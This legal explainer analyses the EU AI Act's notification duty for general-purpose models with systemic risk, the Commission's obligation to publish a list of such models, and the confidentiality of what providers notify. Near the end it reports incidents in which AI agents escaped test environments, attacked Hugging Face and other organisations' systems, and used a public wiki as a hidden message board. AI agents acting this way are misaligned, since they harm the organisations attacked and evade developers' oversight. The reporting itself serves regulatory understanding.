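# The EU's public list of AI models with systemic risk and the confidentiality of what developers notify

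## Which AI models must be notified to the European Commission?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages until August 2028. Chapter V covers companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, if its model belongs to the most capable class. The Commission must publish a list of the models in that class and protect the trade secrets of the companies that notify it.

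Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, and a company's duties depend on what its system is for. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the Act bans a few practices (such as most uses of AI to detect employees' emotions at work), puts heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as border control, requires labels on chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves everything else alone. A model is a component that becomes a system when somebody adds further parts, such as a user interface. Since one model can end up in many products, its developer often can't know in advance what people will do with it, so sorting models by use doesn't work. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026), a legal commentary, compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and one of the most capable models to a jet engine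 that could go into many machines, civilian or military.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that has "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before a market release. It contains no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. That is about the amount of computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on a lot of data. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. A speech-transcription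 model trained with ten times that much computation still isn't general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable.

Under the Act, the company responsible is the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model and wherever it is based.

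General-purpose models with systemic risk are the Act's strictest class of models. "Systemic risk" means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale through the products that contain them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) lists examples of such large-scale harms, including cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, incidents with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material, and humans losing control of an AI. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source developers are exempt from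 some of the Act's ordinary duties, but not from these.

Article 51, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026, has two routes into the class:

- The model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, using criteria in an annex to the Act (Annex XIII).

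Under the first route, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs) in total. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimals. A supercomputer doing a billion billion of them every second would need about 116 days to reach 10^25. This threshold is a hundred times the figure at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose.

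The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but a provider can estimate it fairly easily and in advance, which matters for notification. The Commission reads "the most advanced models" as a standard that changes over time, whereas the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a legal instrument with which it can amend details of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. Article 51(3) requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has 10^25. The longer the threshold stays there, the more models will exceed it while being far less capable than the most advanced ones.

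### What exactly triggers the duty

Article 52(1) requires notification when a model meets the capability condition, and reaching the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. On a literal reading, a company that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and found that it matched the best models in the world would have to notify. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which is not legally binding, supports this reading because it applies the duty to models that meet the compute threshold "or high-impact capabilities".

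The Commission takes a narrower view in its guidelines. Until it adopts a delegated act that adds others, it recognises only two triggers: compute above 10^25, and a sufficiently heavy modification, by another company, of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. (Light fine-tuning doesn't count, because under the European Commission's *General FAQ* a modifier becomes a provider in its own right only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.) On this reading, the developer of a very efficient model below the threshold doesn't have to notify the Commission, and the model joins the class only if the Commission finds out about it and acts. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so companies probably follow the narrower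 reading.

The duty to notify also depends on an intention to reach the EU market, as the Commission refers in its FAQ to models "to be placed on the EU market". A model built purely for research seems to fall outside the duty. Purely internal deployment is less clear, because the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

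### The procedure in Article 52

The provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. If a developer's engineers estimate that a run planned for the spring will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start when the developer knows this, which may be before any training has happened.

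The notification can concern a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. It may have no name yet, and its developer may still change the design or abandon it. At that point the Commission chiefly receives the compute estimate and an explanation of how the company arrived at it. Competitors could learn about the company's plans from this information, so confidentiality raises different concerns than it does for a model already on sale.

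If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the model's training compute. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main training run starts, including further training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model can therefore cross 10^25 when it is already on the market, and the provider must notify the Commission then. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model as posing systemic risk by its own decision, and it can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

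**Arguments against classification.** With its notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The more promising argument is that the model falls short of the most advanced models despite its compute. The provider can support this with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if the model doesn't exist yet. The Commission considers, among other things, how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider may also accept that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't count existing or planned safeguards as a reason, because a model with good safeguards still poses risks that its developer has to keep managing. It isn't obvious what other reasons a provider could give.

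Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider's arguments against classifying its model as one with systemic risk. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its response. The provider can also consult the file, subject to other parties' confidentiality. The final decision includes reasons. Until the Commission decides, the provider must comply with all the duties for models with systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments, those duties are treated as having applied since the model first met the condition for classification. If it accepts them, the model stops being classified as having systemic risk on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

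The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. This route covers models below the compute threshold. The provider's duties then start when it learns of the decision. If the provider should have notified the Commission but didn't, they start earlier, from when the model met the condition.

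The models that companies have notified therefore differ slightly from the models in the systemic-risk class. A provider can notify a model but convince the Commission that it doesn't belong in the class, and the Commission can designate a model that was never notified.

Only a provider whose model the Commission designated under Article 52(4) can request a reassessment under Article 52(5), at the earliest six months after the designation. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. There is no matching procedure for a model that was classified through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind the frontier. This looks like a gap, because "the most advanced models" change every few months and old models could stay in the class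 for a long time.

The last paragraph of the article, 52(6), contains the Commission's duty to publish the list and keep it up to date.

### The bodies involved and the dates

Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and it does so through its AI Office. The office was adding 38 people as enforcement approached, according to an Associated Press report on KIRO 7, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The scientific panel has 60 members and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, The Brussels Times reported.

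The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission has accepted it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, and its signatories include Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Signing the Code doesn't replace notifying the Commission, because the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, while the duty to notify comes from Article 52.

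Three dates matter for notification:

- **2 August 2025:** the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Companies that had already trained a model above the threshold, were training one or were planning to, with a view to releasing it in the EU after that date, had two weeks to notify. From the same day the Commission could designate models and rule on providers' arguments.
- **2 August 2026:** the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including fines. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).
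- **2 August 2027:** the deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025.

So for a year, companies had a legal duty to notify, but the Commission could not fine those that ignored it. The Commission's guidelines apply the longer deadline to older models "throughout their entire lifecycle", and count the provider's own later development of a model as the same model. It seems a company could therefore keep improving a model from before August 2025 and have until August 2027 to notify the Commission, as long as it doesn't start a new main training run.

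### What the July 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It took effect on 27 July, according to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts the official texts. The best-known change postpones the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

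The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 and 52 or Article 78, the general rule on how authorities must treat confidential information. The amendments by the European Parliament and Council skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and later from Article 77 to Article 95. The Commission's consolidated text marks new and amended passages, and it marks none in Articles 51 and 52. *Article 78*, an unofficial reference page, reports that the article's wording was checked against the EU's consolidated version and has not changed since adoption. The three dates above are also unchanged.

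Some related changes affect the bodies that handle notifications. The AI Office is now legally guaranteed adequate resources, and it has sole authority over many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission has taken over assessing codes of practice, a task previously shared by the AI Office and a board of member-state representatives, and it must now publish the result.

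## What must the Commission publish, and when?

Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to ensure that a list of the models with systemic risk is published and to "keep that list up to date". It must do this "without prejudice to the need to observe and protect" intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets under EU and national law.

### What the wording requires

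The word "shall" makes the list compulsory. The Commission can choose where the list appears, and the word "ensure" would let another body host it.

The list has to cover models "with systemic risk", a wider group than the models the Commission has designated. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, has a nearly identical sentence about very large platforms and search engines, but its list consists of "designated" services, according to the copy of the provision in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a page from a compliance company. The similarity is probably deliberate, since *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a January 2024 commentary, traces parts of the political agreement on general-purpose models to the DSA. A platform gets its status from a Commission decision, so the Commission always knows which names belong on the DSA list. Most AI models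 with systemic risk should enter their class through the compute presumption, without any decision, and the Commission relies on companies to tell it about them. A list of only designated models would leave out most of the class.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep the list up to date, which means adding models, correcting entries and removing models that no longer belong. It doesn't say how often the Commission must do this, but developers release new models every few months, so a yearly revision would hardly count as up to date.

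There is also no deadline for the first version. The duty to publish has applied since 2 August 2025, along with the rest of Chapter V. The same article gives providers two weeks to notify and makes them wait six months before asking for a reassessment, so the legislators did think about time limits. They may have wanted to leave the Commission some flexibility, or assumed that a list would follow once notifications came in. Under general principles of EU law, an institution must act within a reasonable time even if the legislation sets no date. The DSA gives a rough idea of what that might be. The first entries in the European Commission's *Very large online platforms and very large online search engines* (2024) have a designation date of 25 April 2023 and a publication date of 14 July 2023, 80 days later. The Commission had an easier job there, because it had already made the decisions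 and the platforms' names weren't secret, but the comparison still suggests months rather than years.

The AI Act also doesn't specify what each entry must contain. A list of model names would satisfy the text, even without the provider's name, the date of classification or the reason for it. The DSA provision doesn't specify the contents of entries either, but the Commission chose to include the type of service and the dates in its DSA list.

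Article 52(6) contains no procedure for objections. A provider that thinks an entry would reveal a secret has no specific right to see the draft entry or delay its publication. The European Commission's guidelines promise a draft decision letter and access to the file, but these concern arguments against classification. The Commission has since adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which contains more detailed procedural safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reports that the regulation covers access to the file and confidential information, and that it has been in force since 10 August 2026. But according to the Commission's statement of its scope, it governs evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, so it doesn't help a provider that only objects to an entry on the list.

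General EU law fills some of this gap. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), a competition case, the Commission wanted to give a complainant documents that a company regarded as business secrets. The Court of Justice held that the Commission must first hear the company, take a reasoned decision and give the company time to challenge it in court. A provider could argue that the Commission must follow the same steps before publishing a disputed entry. That would delay the disputed entry but wouldn't justify holding back the others.

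### How the paragraph came about

The paragraph on the list appeared almost word for word in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 28 November 2023 with which the Council's presidency prepared member states for the final round of negotiations. The draft had "respect and protect" where the Act has "observe and protect". The agreed text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed in February 2024, reproduced on an unofficial page titled *Procedure*, still had the old wording. The change looks like a language edit and probably has no legal significance.

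The rules around the paragraph changed much more. The November draft set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times today's figure. It also presumed that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU belonged to the class because of its reach. By 7 December the negotiators had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and made the number of business users one of the criteria for designation, according to a compromise document seen by Euractiv and summarised in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The list under the November draft would therefore have contained fewer models that qualified on compute alone, and some that qualified because many companies used them. Anyone can roughly observe a model's popularity, but often only the developer knows its training compute. The negotiators thus made membership of the class depend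 more on information that companies keep private, but left the sentence about the list as it was.

They also required earlier notification. The November text gave providers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model met the requirements. The February text added "or it becomes known that these requirements will be met". The Commission would therefore hear about models that didn't exist yet, but again nobody adapted the paragraph on the list. This created the most difficult question about what belongs on the list.

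### Which models need an entry?

A developer may notify the Commission about a model months before releasing it. Suppose one does so in January, for a training run planned for the spring. The run passes 10^25 FLOP in April, and the model goes on sale in the EU in September.

The model doesn't need an entry in January, because the European Commission treats a model as classified "from the moment" it meets one of the two conditions for systemic risk, and this model won't meet either until April. It needs an entry in September, unless the Commission has accepted that it is an exception.

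It is harder to say whether the model belongs on the list between April and September. In favour of an entry, the presumption depends on the compute already used, and the Commission's concept of a model's lifecycle covers the months before release. The Act also expects providers to notify before training ends, which would make little sense if an unreleased model could never be a general-purpose AI model. Against an entry, the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before a market release, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before release from the Act altogether.

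The case against listing a model before its release seems stronger. The early notification duty can be read as an advance warning to the regulator, which works without telling the public, and "systemic risk" presupposes a significant impact on the EU market. However, a model needs an entry before release if its developer uses it internally in a way that counts as placing it on the market.

**Contested classification.** Since a model leaves the class only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, it needs an entry in the meantime.

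The Commission has no deadline for deciding on a provider's arguments against classification. If submitting them kept a model off the list, a provider with a weak case could keep its model off for as long as the Commission took to reply. A provider might object that, under Article 52(3), a model "shall be considered" to have systemic risk once the Commission rejects the arguments, so its status is open until then. Listing it earlier would, on this reading, be unfair, particularly if the provider turns out to be right. Listing the model with a note that its classification is disputed would deal with most of the unfairness.

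If the Commission accepts the arguments, it has to remove the entry, and restore it if it later reverses its decision.

The easiest case is a model the Commission designates against the provider's will. The decision itself puts the model in the class, so the list has to include it. The provider can ask the court to annul the decision under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), but the lawsuit doesn't suspend the decision unless the court orders it, and neither does a request for reassessment. Confidentiality is a weaker objection here than in other cases because the Commission itself made the designation.

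Nothing in Article 52 removes a model from the systemic-risk class because its developer stops selling it, and withdrawal doesn't make the model less capable. The AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA rule that requires the Commission to end a platform's designation if its user numbers stay below the threshold for an uninterrupted year.

It seems sensible to keep a model on the list for as long as anybody still uses it, since the Commission's concept of a model's lifecycle includes its use as well as its availability on the market. A model that the developer has dropped from its own products may still run in other companies' software, and if the developer once published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies will circulate indefinitely. If nobody can run the model any more, the Commission can remove it and still keep the list up to date. Removal would also erase the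 public record that the model had been in the class, because Article 52(6) doesn't require the Commission to keep earlier versions of the list.

The Act requires a list of models, but one model can be sold under several names, because the Commission counts a provider's later development of a model as the same model. Suppose a company sells "Model A" in March, trains it further and sells the result as "Model A Pro" in July. In September it starts a new main training run and calls the outcome "Model A 2". The list would then need two entries, one covering Model A and Model A Pro and the other covering Model A 2. Customers couldn't tell this from the names, and they don't generally know which training run produced the product they bought.

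The entry should arguably match the names on the market. Strictly, the Commission could list the first model as "Model A" and never mention the Pro version, but a reader who looked for "Model A Pro" would then wrongly conclude that it wasn't in the class, and the list would hardly be up to date. A company that heavily modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a separate model, which needs its own entry if it meets the conditions.

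Providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but that extra time doesn't apply to the Commission's duty to publish the list under Article 52(6). An older model with high-impact capabilities already counts as a model with systemic risk, and the text makes no exception for it. In practice, the Commission may not know the training compute of a model that no one has notified. It could find out and designate the model, but this would be awkward while the provider is still within its deadline. The list will therefore probably be incomplete until August 2027, even if the Commission is diligent.

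### Can the Commission leave out a name?

Grammatically, the confidentiality clause applies to the whole duty to publish the list, not just to the details of an entry. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission may leave a model off the list if listing it would reveal a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016/943), a trade secret is information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret.

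A released model's name is public, but its classification as a model with systemic risk may be secret, because outsiders can usually infer from it that training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that never discloses compute might object that the Commission would be disclosing it by listing the model. The DSA doesn't have this problem, since platforms have to publish their own user numbers.

This objection doesn't seem strong enough to keep the name off the list, for the following reasons:

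- The entry would reveal only that the compute is above a known line. The actual figure could be 1.1 × 10^25 or fifty times that, and competitors would care much more about the figure and how the company used the compute.
- If membership of the class were itself a protected secret, every provider could make the same claim and the list could be empty. EU courts avoid interpretations that deprive a provision of its effect.
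- The Act uses the same confidentiality formula in Article 53(1)(b), which requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models. That provision goes on to set a minimum content, so there the formula limits the details and leaves the duty itself in place. Both passages were already in the Council of the European Union's note of November 2023, with the same formula in each.

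The Trade Secrets Directive does not settle the matter. The AI Act's list is without prejudice to trade secret law, and Article 1 of the directive does not affect EU rules that require or allow EU institutions to disclose information submitted by businesses. Because each law accommodates the other, the Commission has to weigh the interests, and the principle of proportionality would steer it towards withholding as little as it can.

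The name of an unreleased model, and even its existence, can be a trade secret, because competitors could infer something about a company's plans from the fact that it is training a very large model. If the Commission did think that such models belong on the list, this would be a good reason to delay their entries until release. In the meantime, it could publish an entry without a name ("one model, provider withheld"), although readers couldn't do much with it.

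Mondaq reports that the Commission hasn't publicly identified the companies that received its first requests for information about safety and security. The Act doesn't require it to name them, so this isn't a precedent for the list.

### Does being on the list have legal effects?

A provider's duties apparently don't depend on whether the Commission has listed its model. Under the Act, they start when the model meets the capability condition or when the provider learns of a designation, and none start on publication. The list therefore records a status that already exists. A provider can't defend itself by pointing out that its model isn't on the list, and listing a model by mistake doesn't create any duties.

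Developers therefore have the same duties whether or not the Commission has published a list. But without one, a company that builds a product on a model can't look up whether the model's developer has the stricter duties, and it can't safely treat a missing name as proof that the developer doesn't.

The lack of legal effect also makes an entry hard to challenge. An action for annulment under Article 263 TFEU requires an act with binding legal effects, and a record probably isn't one. A provider would do better to challenge the decision behind the entry, if there is one. If the model instead entered the class through the presumption, without a decision, the provider could present arguments with its notification and challenge the Commission's decision if it rejects them. A refusal to treat part of an entry as confidential would be easier to bring before a court, because publishing a secret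 can't be undone.

### What can be done if no list appears?

The strongest remedy is an action for failure to act under Article 265 TFEU. The applicant must first call on the Commission to publish the list. If the Commission hasn't defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to bring the case. If the court agrees, it declares the failure unlawful, and the Commission must then take the necessary measures. The court can't write the list itself or decide which models go on it.

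Member states and the other EU institutions, such as the European Parliament, can sue without showing any particular interest. Private parties can sue only over the Commission's failure to adopt an act addressed to them or, according to the case law, one that would concern them directly and individually. A list for the general public is not addressed to anyone. A researcher, a journalist or a campaign group would almost certainly fail at this stage, and so would most companies that build on the models.

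The lack of a deadline is a further difficulty. In *Sweden v Commission* (2015), the EU's General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. The legislation in that case had set a deadline of 13 December 2013, two years before the judgment. A member state that sued over the list would instead have to persuade the court that a reasonable time had passed. The Commission could reply that it was still checking notifications or resolving confidentiality claims. That would be plausible for individual entries, but it would hardly explain the absence of the whole list if some names were undisputed. The Commission could also end the case at any time by publishing something, which might well satisfy the applicant.

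Far more people can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. Any EU citizen, and any person or organisation based in a member state, can do so without showing that the missing list affects them. They must approach the Commission first and complain to the Ombudsman within two years of learning the facts. Unjustified delay can amount to maladministration, so the lack of a deadline matters less here than in court. The Ombudsman can ask the Commission for an explanation, inspect its files and make recommendations, but she can't force it to publish anything. The Commission must respond to recommendations within three months.

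The AI Office's complaint channels are probably the wrong place to challenge an omission by the Commission. The tools that The Brussels Times described in July 2026 take reports of alleged infringements of the Act, including suspected violations by model providers. It isn't clear that they also cover omissions by the Commission, which would in any case be judging its own conduct.

Members of the European Parliament can ask the Commission questions, and Article 230 TFEU obliges it to reply. Written questions normally take up to six weeks, or three if a member uses one of their priority questions. A single member can ask a question with little effort, whereas Parliament has to act as an institution to sue. The answers can be evasive, but a narrow question, such as whether the Commission has received any notifications and on what date it intends to publish the list, leaves less room for evasion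 than a general question about transparency. A written answer could also help a member state considering a lawsuit, because the Commission would have had to state its reason for the delay.

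## Has the list been published, and which models are known to be covered?

The Commission had probably not published its list of models with systemic risk by 4 December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to do so began to apply. Five web searches that day found no official list. The searches alone are weak evidence, because the list could be on an obscure page that search engines miss, but lawyers and journalists follow the AI Act closely, and a list naming the largest AI companies' products would have made news.

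The searches found no official explanation either. The Commission may want to wait until the August 2027 deadline for older models, but this is a guess.

The Commission has published two other lists that readers could easily mistake for this one, but both name organisations rather than models. One names the companies that have signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The other, first released in August 2026, names over 180 organisations that had signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The organisations on both lists volunteered, so confidentiality was hardly an issue. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain no exhaustive list or method for deciding which models have systemic risk, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes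 Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*.

### The claim that the Commission designated three models

According to a law-research web page from June 2026, the Commission named three models as having systemic risk in a May 2026 decision numbered 2026/SR-01. Searches found no official document or news report that confirms this.

The Commission could have designated a model without publishing the decision, because it addresses designations to the provider. It has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, and it didn't need the enforcement powers it gained a year later to do so.

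Still, there are reasons to doubt it. The number doesn't look like that of a Commission decision, which normally has the form C(2026) followed by digits, or (EU) 2026 followed by digits if the Commission publishes it in the Official Journal, though the AI Office could have started its own series. The timing is also odd. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described the Commission's August requests for information as its first regulatory move under the Act, but designating three models in May would have been an earlier and more dramatic one.

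It's also unclear why the Commission would have needed to designate a model. It would mainly do so for models that fall below the compute threshold or whose providers had failed to notify it, and either case would probably have led to a public dispute.

The deadlines on the page need checking against Article 52, which is reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the provisions. The article sets providers no time limits except two weeks for notifying and a six-month wait before a reassessment, and it gives them no grace period for complying after a designation. A later compliance date would make sense only for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, and for all of them it would be 2 August 2027. Any other compliance deadline attached to the decision would be a further reason for doubt.

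Until the Commission or one of the providers confirms the decision, it shouldn't count as evidence that any model is in the class.

### What the Commission has disclosed since August 2026

The Commission's first known use of its new powers was a round of requests for information, which let it demand documents and answers from providers. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, so he probably saw some of the requests. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right for all of them, because Borak reported on 26 August that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about the Commission's aims by Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology. She wrote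 it on the weekend of 29 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

The sources also disagree about which companies "more than 30" refers to. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission gave the figure on 1 September for the requests as a whole. But Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned the safety and security of models, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. If Mondaq is right, most of the recipients may have no model with systemic risk, since the copyright duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model.

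Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which contains the stricter duties. The AI Office could only do this if it had decided which recipients had such models. So it probably keeps an internal record of these models, although the record might be provisional or rest partly on the office's own estimates.

The Commission didn't name the recipients or say which countries they were based in. Virkkunen said some providers hadn't received a request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Even a leaked list of recipients could therefore omit the companies with the most capable models, which would make it a poor substitute for the official list.

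The Commission has said more about OpenAI and Anthropic than about any other companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. On 31 July Foo (2026), a Reuters journalist, quoted officials as saying that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. On 1 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would say only that the Commission was in "close contact" with both.

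A week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. At the Commission's press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said that it could restrict or even recall models, but he wouldn't say when OpenAI's report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met Article 55's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September, so OpenAI may have broken the rule if the report arrived only around then.

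The incident report is also indirect evidence about the list. Article 55 requires only providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so OpenAI and the Commission both seem to treat at least one OpenAI model as having systemic risk. This isn't conclusive, because a company can report an incident voluntarily.

The Commission also refused to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, according to a report by the German news site heise that etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relayed. This is close to what the list should contain, since a model generally needs an entry only once it is on the EU market. If anyone can buy a model, its availability is already public, so it's hard to see what the Commission would be protecting. The refusal makes more sense for a model offered only to a few selected customers, whose identities could be a business secret.

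By 9 October the Commission had become more open about the requests. A news-agency report on the Swiss financial site cash.ch named OpenAI and Anthropic in its headline as companies the Commission had asked for information, and noted that the Commission had not previously named any. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was "investigating" both companies. This may refer only to the requests, which The Star describes as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

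Euronews also asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If the Act does not cover a model that its developer is still testing, that model needs no entry on the list, even if it has already attacked someone's servers.

The closest thing to an official link between the class and a named model is an older, second-hand report. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU Commission Opens Formal AI Act Inquiry Into Anthropic's Unreleased Mythos Model*, relying on the news service Courthouse News, reports that the Commission discussed Claude Mythos with Anthropic under the rules on systemic risk before the model's launch. The headline refers to a formal inquiry, but the text describes discussions, which the Commission can hold without formal proceedings. The discussions suggest that the Commission expected Mythos to be in the class once Anthropic released it.

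### How an outsider could build a substitute list

Without an official list, the obvious place to start is the Code of Practice. It had 29 signatories in early February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on EU digital law. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had signed only the chapter on safety and security.

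A signature doesn't show that a company, such as IBM, has a model with systemic risk, because a company may sign the whole Code and never need its chapter on safety and security. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, that chapter is relevant only to "the small number of providers" with the most advanced models, while the other two, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models.

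xAI's partial signature is more informative. A company that signs nothing but the safety chapter has little reason to do so unless it has a model with systemic risk or expects to have one soon. It could also have wanted to look responsible while avoiding the copyright chapter, but the choice is still better evidence than a signature under all three.

Meta's absence from the signatories is no evidence that its models are outside the class, because the Act's duties also apply to non-signatories. A list based on signatures would include small companies with modest models and leave out one of the largest developers in the world. The signatures also identify companies, while Article 52(6) requires a list of models. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral as examples of companies that the rules would affect,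 but it mentioned models with systemic risk together with other general-purpose models, so a reader can't tell which of the five companies have a model in the stricter class or which models those are.

Some developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will assess dangerous capabilities and what they will do if a model has them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the US and the EU approached. A framework shows that a company thinks its models could be dangerous, but it doesn't show how the company classifies them under EU law, because the company may have published it to comply with American law or to help its reputation.

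Companies also call their models "frontier" models, which sounds like the Act's "most advanced models", but the word has no fixed meaning. Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what it means. A company can use it to advertise a model well behind the best ones, or avoid it for a model that the Act covers. The training-content summaries that the Act requires don't show which models are in the systemic-risk class either, because providers must publish them for other models too.

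The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* of the Code requires documents that are more closely tied to models with systemic risk. Signatories must adopt a safety and security framework, keep it up to date and notify the AI Office of it. They must also write a Model Report for the AI Office on each model with systemic risk, describing the risks they found and how they reduced them. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries of both documents. For a Model Report, the summary is a high-level description of the results and the safeguards.

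A published summary that a company presents as fulfilling this measure would be the best model-level evidence available to outsiders, because signatories only have to write Model Reports for models with systemic risk. The duty to publish has conditions, though:

- Signatories must publish a summary only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. In the first instance, the company itself judges whether it is.
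- They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.
- They don't need to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. If all their models qualify, they don't need to publish a summary of the framework either.

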